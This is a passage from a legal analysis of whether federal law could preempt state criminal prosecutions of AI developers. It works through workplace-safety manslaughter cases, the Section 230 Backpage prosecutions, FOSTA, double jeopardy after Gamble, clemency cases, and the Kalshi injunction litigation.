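Texas relied on its own workplace safety statute, which required employers to provide a reasonably safe place of work. The judges saw no conflict with federal law, because it imposes a similar general duty. Relying on such a statute looks riskier after *Gade*, since a law "directed at workplace safety" is the kind the Supreme Court held preempted. If a state based a manslaughter charge on a duty in its own AI safety act, and Congress had preempted that act, the developer would argue that the charge was preempted too.

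After Michigan's highest court rejected the preemption defence, the Michigan Court of Appeals dismissed the manslaughter charge again in *People v. Hegedus* (1990). An employer has a common-law duty to provide safe equipment, but Hegedus was only a supervisor and did not own the van. The only duties that might have applied to him were in the federal and state safety acts, and prosecutors had not charged him under those. The trial judge in the Chicago Magnet Wire case also dismissed all the charges after the case returned to him, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Chicago Magnet Wire Corp*.

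An AI prosecution is safest when it rests on a duty that existed before any AI law, such as a manufacturer's duty of care over its products. The company will owe such a duty more clearly than an individual engineer or manager will, so prosecutors may find it easier to charge the company.

The four workplace rulings don't settle what happens when the defendant has obeyed every federal rule. The Illinois court thought a state was unlikely to prosecute an employer who complied with OSHA standards, and the New York court called the worry about such prosecutions "hollow". In AI the worry would be real, because a developer might follow a federal testing protocol exactly and still release a model that helps someone to kill. The state could prosecute on the theory that careful engineers would have done more than the protocol required, and the developer would have a stronger conflict argument than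 any of these employers had.

### Section 230 and the Backpage prosecutions

Section 230 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for defamatory posts by its users. It does not impair enforcement of any "Federal criminal statute", but it has no similar general exemption for state criminal law. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, and "no liability may be imposed under any State or local law" that is inconsistent with it.

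Backpage, a classified advertising site that charged for adult ads, became the main test of that omission. Washington made it a felony in 2012 to knowingly publish, or indirectly cause someone to publish, an advertisement for sex that depicted a minor. A site could defend itself by showing that it had checked the identification of the person in the advertisement. Tennessee and New Jersey passed similar laws. Backpage sued in all three states, and by the end of 2013 federal judges had blocked the laws, finding conflicts with Section 230 and the First Amendment. The judge in the Washington case inferred from the text that Congress, having exempted federal criminal law, would have said so if it had meant to exempt state criminal law too.

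California tried ordinary criminal law instead. In 2016 its attorney general, Kamala Harris, charged Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, with pimping, which in California includes living off a prostitute's earnings. She also charged him and two former executives, Michael Lacey and James Larkin, with conspiracy. California's pimping law is general and older than the internet, but the Section 230 defence still succeeded because it depends on what the charge treats the defendant as having done, not on how general the statute is.

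Judge Michael Bowman of the Sacramento County Superior Court dismissed the case that December in *Court's Final Ruling on Demurrer* (2016). He held that taking money for posts is part of publishing, and that nothing else the defendants had done was illegal unless one considered what the advertisers had written. Prosecutors had argued that Backpage created its own content by copying escort ads to two other sites, cropping the pictures and adding lines such as "Interested in Men". Bowman called this republication and found that the added lines did not contribute materially to what made the ads unlawful.

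He distinguished the case of Kevin Bollaert. A California appeals court had upheld Bollaert's convictions for extortion and misusing personal information earlier that year. Bollaert ran a website for nude photographs posted without the subjects' consent. The site required posters to enter the victim's full name, age, location and Facebook link, and Bollaert charged victims to have the material removed through another site. Because he required the unlawful information, Bollaert became a provider of it and lost his immunity. Section 230 therefore allows some state prosecutions of website operators, but the state has to show that the operator helped to make the content illegal.

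Instead of appealing, Harris filed new charges before a different judge, this time including money laundering (Reason, 2017). Prosecutors alleged that Backpage had used shell companies and misleading billing descriptions to hide its transactions from card companies. American Express had signalled that it would stop processing Backpage's payments after May 1, 2015, but the site allegedly kept putting them through. California's money-laundering statute lets serious federal crimes count as the underlying offence, so prosecutors could rely on federal bank and wire fraud.

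In August 2017 Judge Lawrence Brown again dismissed the pimping charges but let the money-laundering case go forward, the Daily Journal's *Judge allows some criminal charges against Backpage executives to move forward* (2017) reported. Under his ruling in the Sacramento County Superior Court, *People v Ferrer*, Section 230 did not apply to the laundering charges based on fraud because they concerned the company's "financial operations" and did not depend on publishing anyone's speech. In April 2018 Ferrer pleaded guilty to money laundering in California and to conspiracy in federal court.

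Prosecutors of AI companies could do the same. If a company lied to its bank, insurer or customers about what its system produced, a fraud charge would not depend on whether federal law protected the output. But the charge may not address the real grievance, as with Backpage, whose critics cared about trafficked children rather than the company's dealings with American Express.

### The 2018 amendment

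Bowman had written that revisiting the immunity was up to Congress. When Brown ruled, Eric Goldman's blog noted that bills to amend Section 230 were already pending. Congress enacted a version of them in April 2018 as the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. It created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also let states bring criminal charges, despite Section 230, over conduct that would violate the federal sex-trafficking statute. States can do the same for conduct that would amount to the new federal offence, provided that promoting prostitution is illegal in the place the defendant targeted.

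FOSTA therefore lets a state prosecute under its own statute in its own courts, but only for conduct that is also a federal crime. This reverses the usual effect of copying a federal crime. Arizona's immigration registration offence was preempted even though it matched the federal one, because Congress had not authorized states to act.

Congress could write an AI statute in the same way, displacing state rules for developers but allowing state charges for conduct that violates federal rules. That would give local prosecutors a role, which they lack under the FRONTIER Act. It would do little to preserve homicide charges, though, because a developer whose carelessness caused a death might not have broken any federal AI rule. Congress would therefore need to pair such a clause with a general exemption for state criminal law.

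### How much the wording decided

The difference in wording explains much of the difference in results. The workplace act preserves liability under "any law" on injuries and deaths, and courts read that to include manslaughter. Section 230 preserves federal criminal law but bars inconsistent liability under state law, and courts dismissed pimping charges on that basis. Both Sacramento judges also treated "liability" as including criminal conviction, which gives some support to the concern about the same word in the White House framework.

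The outcomes depended on the facts as well as the statutory wording. The employers had poisoned or buried their own workers, while the Backpage charges depended on what advertisers wrote. Even without a savings clause, the workplace prosecutors could have relied on the presumption against preemption and a good argument that a manslaughter law is not a safety standard. But the Backpage pimping charges would probably have survived the immunity defence if Congress had left the word "Federal" out of the exemption for criminal statutes.

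### Text that an AI system writes

Section 230 is already in force, so a state charge over an AI system's output may have to get past it whatever Congress does about preemption. A savings clause in a new AI statute would not remove that obstacle if it were limited to "this Act". The issue would arise, for example, if Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI led to charges over what ChatGPT told a user.

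The immunity covers only information that "another information content provider" supplied, and the statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An AI company could say that its model rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request, so the real providers are the user and the people who wrote the training data. It could cite a case that Bowman relied on, in which Yelp kept its immunity even though it had turned customers' reviews into star ratings. The state would answer that nobody else wrote the model's sentences, and that a company that trained the model and chose its instructions is at least partly responsible for them.

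The state has the stronger argument when the system composes new text. The words "in part" set a low threshold, and a detailed answer about how to carry out a killing is much further from republication than a cropped photograph is. But a search tool that displays a passage from someone's website resembles Backpage copying an advertisement. A summary falls in between. The company has a fair claim to immunity if the summary repeats a libel from the original page, but not if the model invented the libel.

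At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text an AI system generates, because generating it goes beyond selecting other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a challenge she had seen in a video, the Third Circuit held that a platform's algorithmic recommendations can be its own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. Other appeals courts have held that Section 230 does protect recommendations. If the Third Circuit is right, the argument that AI-generated text falls outside Section 230 should be stronger.

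Two early rulings on chatbots were not decided on Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. Character Technologies argued instead that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to accept at that stage that they were speech. An AI company has reason to be wary of combining the two defences, because the more firmly it claims the output as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided it.

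## When state and federal prosecutors pursue the same conduct

Michael Cohen pleaded guilty in federal court over the payment that later led Manhattan prosecutors to charge Trump. Such overlap is common in the United States, and AI cases will produce it too. Federal prosecutors might charge a gang that uses cloned voices to defraud pensioners, or drop the case, while a district attorney prepares state charges over the same calls. Under the rule of dual sovereignty, a state and the federal government may each prosecute the same act. A defendant therefore cannot block the second trial just because the first took place, but can still argue that Congress has displaced the state's law.

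### Two governments, two offences

In November 2015 a police officer in Mobile, Alabama, found a loaded handgun in Terance Gamble's car during a traffic stop. Gamble had a robbery conviction, so Alabama law made it a crime for him to have the gun. He pleaded guilty and received ten years in prison, all but one of them suspended. Federal prosecutors then charged him with possessing the same gun under a very similar federal law, and he received almost three more years. Gamble argued that the second prosecution violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids putting anyone in jeopardy twice for "the same offence". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his argument by seven votes to two in *Gamble v. United States* (2019).

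Justice Alito reasoned for the majority that an offence is a violation of a law and that each law belongs to the government that made it, so one act can be two offences. He borrowed an example from an 1852 decision: a man who assaults a federal marshal both obstructs federal legal process and breaches the peace of the state. Texas and 35 other states had asked the Court to keep the rule.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because a second trial is the same ordeal for the defendant whichever government brings it. She thought the American people had created both governments and that the two should not do together what neither could do alone. Justice Gorsuch, also dissenting, objected that the federal government can prosecute a man even after a state jury has acquitted him. Likewise, if a federal jury acquitted an AI company of fraud, the Constitution would not stop a state from charging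 it over the same statements.

The Court has left defendants two narrow arguments against a second prosecution. In 1959 it suggested that the Constitution might bar a state prosecution that was merely a "sham and a cover" for a federal one, though appeals courts have read that exception narrowly. The second argument comes from an 1820 case about a militiaman whom Pennsylvania had tried for the federal offence of desertion. The *Gamble* majority read that case to mean that two governments may not both try a person for breaking the same government's law. This reading could affect how Congress drafts an AI statute. If Congress let district attorneys prosecute a federal AI crime in state court, a trial by either government would probably bar both from trying the defendant again on that charge. If it instead let states charge the same conduct under their own statutes, as FOSTA does for sex trafficking,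 both governments could prosecute.

### Why the rule does not answer preemption

Dual sovereignty applies only where both governments have a valid law to enforce. Gamble had no real ground for arguing that federal law displaced the state's gun law, because the federal gun statute has a savings clause disclaiming any intention to occupy the field. Steve Nelson, a Communist whom Pennsylvania convicted of sedition, did have grounds for that argument. Pennsylvania's highest court reversed his conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal because Congress had displaced the state law, even though Pennsylvania was a separate sovereign.

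The justices in *Nelson* also said they would not assume Congress meant to allow double punishment unless there was a compelling indication that it did. An AI developer facing heavy federal penalties could cite that remark as evidence that Congress meant to displace state prosecution, but it carries little weight alone. In *Fox v. Ohio*, the counterfeiting case, the defendant argued that Ohio must lack power over the crime because otherwise two trials would be possible. The Court rejected that argument in 1847, and the majority in *Gamble* relied on the decision.

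A judge should decide the preemption defence first, because if it succeeds, the state has no offence to charge and double jeopardy does not arise. If it fails, the defendant may still have a defence under the state's own law.

### State statutes and the Justice Department's policy

States can protect defendants more than the Constitution requires. Ginsburg noted in dissent that more than half the states forbid prosecuting some or all offences again after a federal or state court has decided the case.

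New York's statute matters most in financial crime. It bars separate prosecutions for two offences based on the same act or criminal transaction, even if the first case was federal. One exception applies if each offence has an element that the other lacks and the two laws are "designed to prevent very different kinds of harm or evil".

That exception should cover a manslaughter charge against a company that has already pleaded guilty to breaking federal AI reporting rules, because the manslaughter law protects life and the reporting rules keep regulators informed. It probably wouldn't cover a state fraud charge after a federal fraud conviction over the same lies. State double-jeopardy statutes are therefore most likely to block fraud charges, which are also the charges most likely to survive preemption. The Great American AI Act draft would make this problem more common, because its heavier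 penalties for AI fraud would give federal prosecutors a reason to bring more of these cases.

The bar also depends on how far the federal case went. According to a report on the New York law by the Florida public radio station WUWF (2019), double jeopardy begins only when a court convenes a jury or the defendant pleads guilty. Large companies often resolve federal criminal investigations through deferred prosecution agreements, in which the government agrees to drop a charge if the company keeps certain promises. The company does not plead guilty, so New York could still charge it, and its written admissions would help the state's case.

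Under the Justice Department's Petite policy, named after a 1960 case, federal prosecutors generally pursue conduct that a state has already prosecuted only if the first case left a substantial federal interest "demonstrably unvindicated" and a senior official approves. Defendants cannot enforce the policy in court, according to an appeals court ruling cited in the department's guidance for prosecutors.

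The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who follow their own statutes and local custom. *Trump can't pardon state crimes* (Nickel, 2025) describes an "unwritten rule" that states step back when the federal government brings a big case, since it has more resources and one case is enough. Wiley Nickel, a former Democratic congressman then running for district attorney in Wake County, North Carolina, argued that Trump's pardons had destroyed the reason for the custom. He had an obvious political interest in making that argument, but his account of the custom helps explain why state charges rarely followed large federal fraud cases.

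### Manafort and Bannon

Paul Manafort, who had chaired Trump's 2016 campaign, was convicted in federal court in 2018 of crimes that included bank fraud. In March 2019 Cyrus Vance, then Manhattan's district attorney, charged him under state law. A president could not have pardoned a conviction on those charges. The indictment had 16 counts, including mortgage fraud and falsifying business records, according to JURIST's *New York state court dismisses state fraud charges against Paul Manafort* (2020).

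Judge Maxwell Wiley dismissed all of the state charges on December 18, 2019. The New York Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously rejected Vance's appeal the next October in *People v Manafort* (2020). Nobody disputed that the state and federal charges concerned the same fraud against the same victims. Vance's office pointed to differences between the state and federal statutes, but the judges held that these fell far short of showing "very different kinds" of harm, since all of the statutes targeted fraudulent transactions. They decided the case entirely on the state's double-jeopardy law and did not discuss preemption.

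New York had changed that law two months before Wiley's ruling. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the amendment on October 16, 2019, according to Free Speech For People (2019), an advocacy group that supported it. Under the amendment, a person who receives presidential clemency for a federal crime can lose the protection of the state statute. Its sponsor, Todd Kaminsky, a state senator and former federal prosecutor, feared that a president might use pardons to shield people from any punishment. Andy Goodell, a Republican in the Assembly, called it a poke in the eye to Trump. The change did not help Vance because Trump did not pardon Manafort until December 2020, two months after the appeal.

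Trump pardoned Steve Bannon, his former strategist, much earlier in the process, before any trial. Federal prosecutors had charged Bannon in 2020 with defrauding donors to We Build the Wall, a charity that raised money for a private wall on the Mexican border, and the pardon came in January 2021. The following year Manhattan's district attorney brought state charges, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Steve Bannon pleads not guilty in wall-building scheme* (2022) called a "state-level reboot" of the federal case. Because Bannon had pleaded not guilty in the federal case and never faced a jury there, the state did not need the 2019 amendment to charge him.

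On February 11, 2025, Steve Bannon pleaded guilty to one count of scheme to defraud, a low-level felony, and avoided jail (Sisak, Associated Press, 2025). He must stay out of trouble for three years and accept limits on his charity work, according to WBHM's *Trump ally Steve Bannon pleads guilty and avoids jail time*. The result was modest for a case that had begun in federal court more than four years earlier, but the pardon did not prevent a conviction.

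The two cases suggest that a state has more freedom to prosecute when a pardon comes before trial than when it comes after a conviction. If a president pardoned an AI executive the day after a federal indictment, New York could charge the executive over the same conduct. If the pardon came after a guilty plea, the state would have to rely on the 2019 amendment. Legislators designed that amendment with a president's allies in mind, so an executive with no connection to the president could argue that it does not apply.

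### Parallel cases in securities and crypto

State and federal authorities often divide a financial case and pursue their parts at the same time. While Manhattan's district attorney prosecuted the former leaders of Dewey & LeBoeuf, the SEC sued some of the same people in civil court. Joel Sanders, the firm's former finance chief, was fined $1 million and sentenced to community service but not prison. A New York appeals court upheld his conviction in *People v Sanders*.

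State and federal authorities reversed roles in the case of GPB Capital, which raised money for private equity funds. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the company and its founder, David Gentile, in 2021. Federal prosecutors brought the criminal case, and in August 2024 a jury convicted Gentile and another executive of misleading more than 10,000 investors. A judge sentenced Gentile to seven years, according to the Justice Department.

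States also prosecute large crypto thefts without federal help. The Brooklyn District Attorney charged a man with tricking scores of investors across the country into moving their savings into digital wallets he controlled, then laundering the money through mixing services and gambling sites. Many AI-assisted frauds will also involve a caller who pretends to be someone the victim trusts. Although this was not a joint prosecution, it is evidence that a local prosecutor can handle a fraud with victims in many states.

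### What states did after the 2025 and 2026 clemency

Presidential clemency covers only federal offences. The clearest recent example in a financial case comes from Arkansas. Joseph Schwartz owned a company that ran nursing homes there and elsewhere. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to state charges of Medicaid fraud and tax evasion, and the court ordered him to pay about $1.8 million in restitution, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's *New York Man Convicted of Medicaid Fraud and Tax Evasion*. The plea agreement let him serve his one-year state sentence in a federal prison, alongside a three-year federal sentence for tax fraud.

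Trump pardoned Schwartz that November, three months into the federal sentence. Arkansas's Republican attorney general, Tim Griffin, asked a court to make him serve the rest of his state term, and the judge ordered him to report by December 29 (Arkansas Attorney General, *Circuit Court Orders Joseph Schwartz to Report to Arkansas Department of Corrections*). Schwartz went to a state prison. The parole board approved his release less than a month after the order (DeMillo 2026, *Nursing Home Owner Pardoned by Trump Granted Parole in Arkansas*). The state conviction and restitution order did not depend on the federal case, but Arkansas had made its prison term easier to avoid by letting him serve it in federal custody.

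States have been slower to file new charges. George Santos, a former Republican congressman from Long Island, pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges in 2024 and received 87 months in prison. Nassau County District Attorney Anne Donnelly joined federal officials in announcing the sentence, according to the IRS's *Ex-congressman George Santos sentenced to 87 months in prison for wire fraud*. After Trump commuted the sentence in October 2025, *Long Island prosecutors may bring local charges against ex-Rep. George Santos* (Katersky, 2025) reported that Donnelly's office did not rule out state charges. No state prosecution appears to have followed.

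The New Republic's *The Good News* argues that New York could charge Santos with offences such as grand larceny and identity theft because the 2019 amendment covers a pardon "or other form of clemency", which includes commutations. That reading of the text is sound, but Donnelly would still have to show that Santos falls within the amendment, and his guilty plea means she could not avoid the question as Manhattan did with Bannon.

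Gentile had served twelve days of his seven-year sentence when Trump commuted it in November 2025. In a letter to Gentile, Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the commutation cost victims more than $15.5 million in restitution. The Associated Press reported in *Trump commutes prison sentence for former private equity executive David Gentile* (2025) that the government had agreed to no restitution in the criminal case and that repayments were being handled through civil suits. New York's earlier case against Gentile was a civil suit, through which the state can seek money but cannot put him back in prison.

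Federal civil enforcement has sometimes stopped along with the criminal case. The SEC dropped its suits against the media founder Carlos Watson, the truck company founder Trevor Milton and the financier Devon Archer after Trump granted them clemency. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Enforcers Ease Up on Fraudsters After Trump Criminal Pardons*, clemency recipients sentenced for securities fraud originally owed a combined $176 million in restitution and criminal fines. The Governor of California's *Trump pardons wipe nearly $2 billion in victim repayment and taxpayer recovery* (2026) gives a far larger total because it also covers Medicare fraud, tax fraud and other crimes. Governor Gavin Newsom is a prominent opponent of the president, and a state could not recover much of that money because it belonged to the federal government.

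Federal prosecutors can also drop a case without a pardon. Fox Business' *Federal prosecutors to drop charges against alleged mastermind* reported that the Justice Department planned to abandon its case against Matthew Goettsche, accused of running a $722 million crypto fraud. Because he was still awaiting trial, dropping the charges would not normally bar a state case on double-jeopardy grounds. A state would still need witnesses, records and an unexpired statute of limitations, and the federal indictment dated from 2019.

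Florida has gone furthest in reviewing federal clemency, but the decisions under review are a Democratic president's. In February 2026, police arrested Oscar Fowler on what the state called the equivalents of his federal charges. President Biden had commuted his sentence of twelve and a half years for drug and gun crimes. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, ordered prosecutors to examine every Biden commutation and pardon signed by autopen that affected the state, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Arrest of Dangerous Criminal*. Fowler's case does not involve finance, but it shows how readily a state can revive a federal case when its officials want to.

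### How far these cases help with AI

The figures usually cited for second prosecutions are rough. At the hearing in *Gamble*, a government lawyer estimated that the Justice Department approves "about a hundred" a year under the Petite policy, while the transcript elsewhere refers to a "few hundred" successive prosecutions. These figures cover federal cases that follow state ones, for crimes of every kind. They exclude state cases that follow federal ones and do not separate out financial crime. Comparing the Justice Department's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* (2025) with state court records could provide an estimate of the number of state cases after clemency.

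Even without a total count, the cases fit the ruling in *Kansas v. Garcia*. Federal charges do not normally displace state fraud charges, and a state can continue its prosecution after federal prosecutors stop theirs.

The cases are weaker evidence about a federal statute that gave one agency exclusive authority over AI. Published accounts favour prosecutions that went ahead, because there is usually no ruling when a district attorney decides not to charge someone because federal law might block the case. The defendants who were charged also had little reason to argue preemption, because they had stolen money or lied to banks, investors and donors, and Congress had generally left state law on those subjects alone. Schwartz's case is a particularly poor guide to AI because the federal government expects states to investigate Medicaid fraud and pays most of the cost. In derivatives, where a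 federal agency does have exclusive jurisdiction, Kalshi raised preemption against the states at once and won a court order against Arizona.

Preemption would also make federal clemency more powerful. Schwartz still had nine months to serve after his pardon because Arkansas had a valid conviction of its own. If Congress displaced state charges against AI developers, a presidential pardon of a developer's executives would end their criminal exposure for that conduct nationwide.

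## Which court decides, and whether a prosecution can be stopped

A defendant who thinks federal law has displaced a state charge can raise that defence before the state judge hearing the case. Companies often prefer to sue in federal court to try to stop the prosecution before trial. Once the state has filed charges, federal law makes that very difficult unless the federal government brings the suit. Such a suit paused Arizona's case against Kalshi, and another could pause an AI prosecution.

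### Raising the defence in state court

The Supremacy Clause binds state judges, so a state trial court must rule on preemption if the defendant raises it, usually in a motion to dismiss. The defence sometimes succeeds at this stage, as it did when trial judges dismissed the first charges against Chicago Magnet Wire's managers and Backpage's executives. The state can normally appeal, as Illinois did successfully in the Chicago Magnet Wire case.

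A defendant who loses the motion usually has to stand trial and appeal after a conviction, because higher courts seldom step in earlier. The U.S. Supreme Court generally waits until the state courts have finished. Police stopped Ramiro Garcia for speeding in 2012, and the Court did not decide *Kansas v. Garcia* until 2020. An AI company whose executives were under indictment for that long would struggle to raise money or win contracts.

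### Suing first in federal court

In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court confirmed that a federal judge may order a state official not to enforce a state law that violates federal law. Minnesota had limited railway rates and set penalties so heavy that no company would risk breaking the limits to test them. A company can therefore sue before it breaks the state law, but it must show a real threat of enforcement.

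Mississippi's attorney general sent Google a 79-page subpoena and threatened legal action over material that its services carried. A federal trial judge blocked him, but the Fifth Circuit lifted the order in *Google v. Hood* (2016) because the subpoena had no force until a state court enforced it and the threats were too vague for a federal court to judge. An AI company that sues at the first request for documents could fail for the same reasons.

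Congress can also bar these suits by statute, because judges created them. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause does not itself give anyone a right to sue.

### The Anti-Injunction Act

The Anti-Injunction Act, which dates from 1793, forbids federal courts to halt proceedings in state courts. It has three exceptions: when Congress has expressly authorised an injunction, when a federal court needs one to protect its own jurisdiction, and when one protects a judgment the court has already given. A company can't avoid the act by asking for an order against the prosecutor instead of the state court.

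A strong preemption argument does not create a fourth exception. In *Amalgamated Clothing Workers v. Richman Brothers* (1955), a union asked a federal court to stop a state lawsuit over picketing, a subject Congress had largely given to the National Labor Relations Board. The Supreme Court refused, even assuming that federal law had displaced the state court's power. The union had to make its argument in the state courts and appeal if it lost. An AI developer relying on an exclusive-authority clause would probably have to do the same.

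The act does not stop a federal judge from forbidding charges that a state has not yet filed. Appeals courts disagree about charges that a state files after the company has sued but before the judge has ruled.

One of the exceptions might help a developer, depending on how Congress words its AI law. The Supreme Court treats section 1983, the main federal civil-rights statute, as an express authorisation of injunctions. In *Golden State Transit v. Los Angeles* (1989), it let a taxi company use section 1983 because federal labour law gave the company a right to be free of the city's interference. A federal clause that gave developers a right to build models free of state regulation might support a similar suit, though *Younger v. Harris* could still bar the injunction.

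### Younger v. Harris

California charged John Harris under an old law against advocating violent political change after he handed out leaflets. He persuaded a federal court to block the prosecution as a violation of free speech. In *Younger v. Harris* (1971), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that federal judges should not interfere with a pending state prosecution if the defendant can raise the federal argument in the state case. The cost and anxiety of defending a criminal case do not justify an exception, but bad faith can, which generally means that prosecutors had no reasonable expectation of a valid conviction.

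A company does not escape *Younger* by suing first. In *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975), the owners of a California cinema sued in federal court after police seized copies of a film. Prosecutors added the owners to a state criminal case the day after the owners finished serving the federal complaint. The Supreme Court held that *Younger* applied because the federal court had not yet done anything of substance on the merits.

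In *Doran v. Salem Inn* (1975), three Long Island bars challenged a local ban on topless dancing. The authorities charged one bar after it resumed the dancing. The Supreme Court held that *Younger* blocked that bar's claim, but it let the other two, which faced no charges, keep a preliminary injunction protecting them while their lawsuit continued.

States therefore have good reason to file charges quickly. New Jersey only threatened Kalshi with enforcement, so federal judges could decide the company's preemption claim, and the state lost in the Third Circuit. Arizona charged the company within days and defeated its request for an injunction without having to win the argument about derivatives law.

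A preemption claim could overcome *Younger* if it were obvious enough. In *New Orleans Public Service v. Council of New Orleans* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a substantial preemption claim was not enough but left open whether a "facially conclusive" one might be. A company charged under a state law that required safety tests during model training could make that argument if the development-only ban were in force. The argument would be much weaker against a manslaughter charge, because the company would first have to persuade the judge that the prosecution regulated development at all.

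### Moving the case to federal court

Removal transfers a case from state to federal court. The usual removal rules cover civil suits, and even in those, a federal defence such as preemption is not enough to justify removal. The main exception for criminal cases lets federal officers, and people acting under them, remove a state prosecution over their official work if they have a plausible federal defence. Trump has used this provision to try to move his New York criminal case.

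An AI company could rarely move a state prosecution to federal court on the ground that it acted under a federal officer. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the tobacco company made that argument because the Federal Trade Commission closely supervised how it tested cigarettes. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, since complying with regulation is not the same as helping the government do its work. Submitting a model for federal safety tests would probably not be enough either. A developer that built a system for the military under contract would have a better claim if the charge arose from that contract.

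After removal to federal court, the state's lawyers would still prosecute the defendant for a state crime, but a federal judge would preside and decide the preemption defence. The state court can continue the case while the federal judge considers a removal request, though it cannot enter a conviction unless the federal court sends the case back.

### Why the federal government stands differently

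The federal government can sue a state by name, which state immunity generally prevents a private company from doing. The Anti-Injunction Act also does not bind the federal government. The Supreme Court established this in *Leiter Minerals v. United States* (1957). Leiter Minerals had sued the government's tenants in state court over oil and gas rights beneath federal land in Louisiana, and the United States asked a federal court to halt that case. The justices saw no sign that Congress had meant the act to stop the government from protecting its own interests. In *NLRB v. Nash-Finch* (1971), they extended the exception to a federal agency that wanted to stop a state court from regulating conduct within the agency's authority.

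The law is less settled on whether *Younger* applies when the United States sues a state. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Arizona, held in *United States v. Morros* (2001) that it does not. An older Sixth Circuit decision took the opposite view.

### Arizona, step by step

Arizona's gaming department ordered Kalshi to stop operating and warned that criminal charges might follow. Kalshi sued state officials in federal court on March 12, 2026. On March 17, Arizona filed its twenty counts in state court. The law firm Katten's note *Federal court blocks Arizona from enforcing gambling laws* calls this the first criminal prosecution of a prediction market. Judge Liburdi denied Kalshi a temporary restraining order (a short emergency injunction) and asked both sides to address the Anti-Injunction Act and *Younger*.

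The Justice Department and the CFTC sued Arizona on April 2, and the judge joined their suit with Kalshi's. On April 8 he refused Kalshi a preliminary injunction because the Anti-Injunction Act protected the state's pending case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Loses Bid to Halt Arizona Criminal Suit As CFTC Acts* (2026). Two days later he granted the CFTC a restraining order that suspended the prosecution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Wins Reprieve From Arizona Criminal Case at CFTC’s Urging* (2026). He replaced it with a preliminary injunction on May 5.

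In its May order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona noted that the federal government's motion rested on "substantially the same grounds" as the one Kalshi had just lost. Little had changed except the party asking, and the government could prove harm more easily. Under *Younger*, the burden of defending a prosecution counts for little, but the judge presumed that the United States suffers irreparable harm whenever a state enforces a preempted law.

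The injunction goes beyond the charges against Kalshi and bars Arizona from enforcing its gambling laws over event contracts on any federally regulated exchange. It also bars "any subpoena process or other compulsory investigative process" related to those contracts, so state investigators could not keep compelling evidence while they waited for an appeal. The order in *Cuomo v. Clearing House*, by contrast, stopped New York's subpoenas to national banks but left the state free to sue them.

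Kalshi appealed its own defeat on May 8, even though the injunction the federal government had won already protected it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Will Return to Ninth Circuit, This Time Against Arizona* (2026). The appeal was prudent because the government could drop its suit or settle with Arizona without asking the company.

Arizona appealed too. ICT, a news outlet that covers Native American affairs, reported that the Ninth Circuit had put the state's appeal on hold while it considered Nevada's dispute with Kalshi and other cases. The court's August 28 ruling for Nevada cleared the way for a request to end the Arizona injunction but did not lift it automatically. Duda (2026) reported in *Ninth Circuit backs state regulation for online prediction market sports wagers* that, on the day of the decision, the office of Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, had not decided what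 to do about enforcement.

The Ninth Circuit has since refused to rehear the Nevada case (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi Denied Ninth Circuit Rehearing and Enjoined on Tribal Land*). It is unclear whether the Arizona injunction is still in force. Even if a court lifts it for sports contracts, the election betting counts could stay blocked, because the Ninth Circuit sent the election betting question back to the Nevada trial judge.

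### Utah and New York

Federal suits have been less successful elsewhere. Kalshi sued in February, before Utah had charged it, so there was no prosecution to block the suit, but neither the trial judge nor the Tenth Circuit granted the company protection.

The CFTC's own suit has not stopped Utah either. Kalshi had already left the state, where it had more than 177,000 users by its own count (Levy, 2026, *Utah asks to drop charges against Kalshi and its founders*). On December 4, Judge Robert Shelby formally denied the CFTC a restraining order. He could not conclude that federal regulation of swaps left "no room" for Utah to regulate transactions that amount to gambling (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026, *Judge rules against Trump administration on Utah’s Kalshi crackdown*). The CFTC can still seek a longer-lasting injunction. *Leiter Minerals* lets the federal government ask for an order when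 a private company can't, but the government still has to show that it is likely to win on preemption.

New York has brought a civil case against Kalshi, seeking more than $36 billion, according to the CFTC. On November 20, federal judge Lorna Schofield rejected the CFTC's emergency request to block the case (Halvorsen 2026, *Kalshi TRO denial*). Three days later, however, the state judge hearing the case, Melissa Crane, refused the attorney general's request to shut Kalshi down immediately. She told the lawyers "I might be reversed in a minute" if she granted it, and set a schedule leading to a fuller hearing in early January. Because Kalshi has its headquarters in New York, a shutdown order there could have stopped its event contracts nationwide.

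### Whether the Justice Department would sue over AI

If Congress displaced some state AI crimes, a charged developer might have to wait years for a ruling on preemption while a similar company with the Justice Department's support got one within weeks. The department would choose which prosecutions to challenge and would not have to help every company with a good argument. An administration in dispute with a developer could let a state case against that developer proceed. Someone charged with cloning a voice to rob a pensioner could expect no federal help, though their preemption argument would usually be weak.

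A new administration could also withdraw the federal suit, and the state could resume its prosecution when the injunction ended. A developer would therefore do well to maintain its own suit, as Kalshi did.

The Justice Department now has little basis for such a suit, because Congress has not enacted an AI preemption statute and the December 2025 executive order does not displace state law. As of early December 2026, the department's AI Litigation Task Force does not appear to have challenged any state criminal law. The department's best-known intervention, in xAI's suit against Colorado, concerned a civil law.

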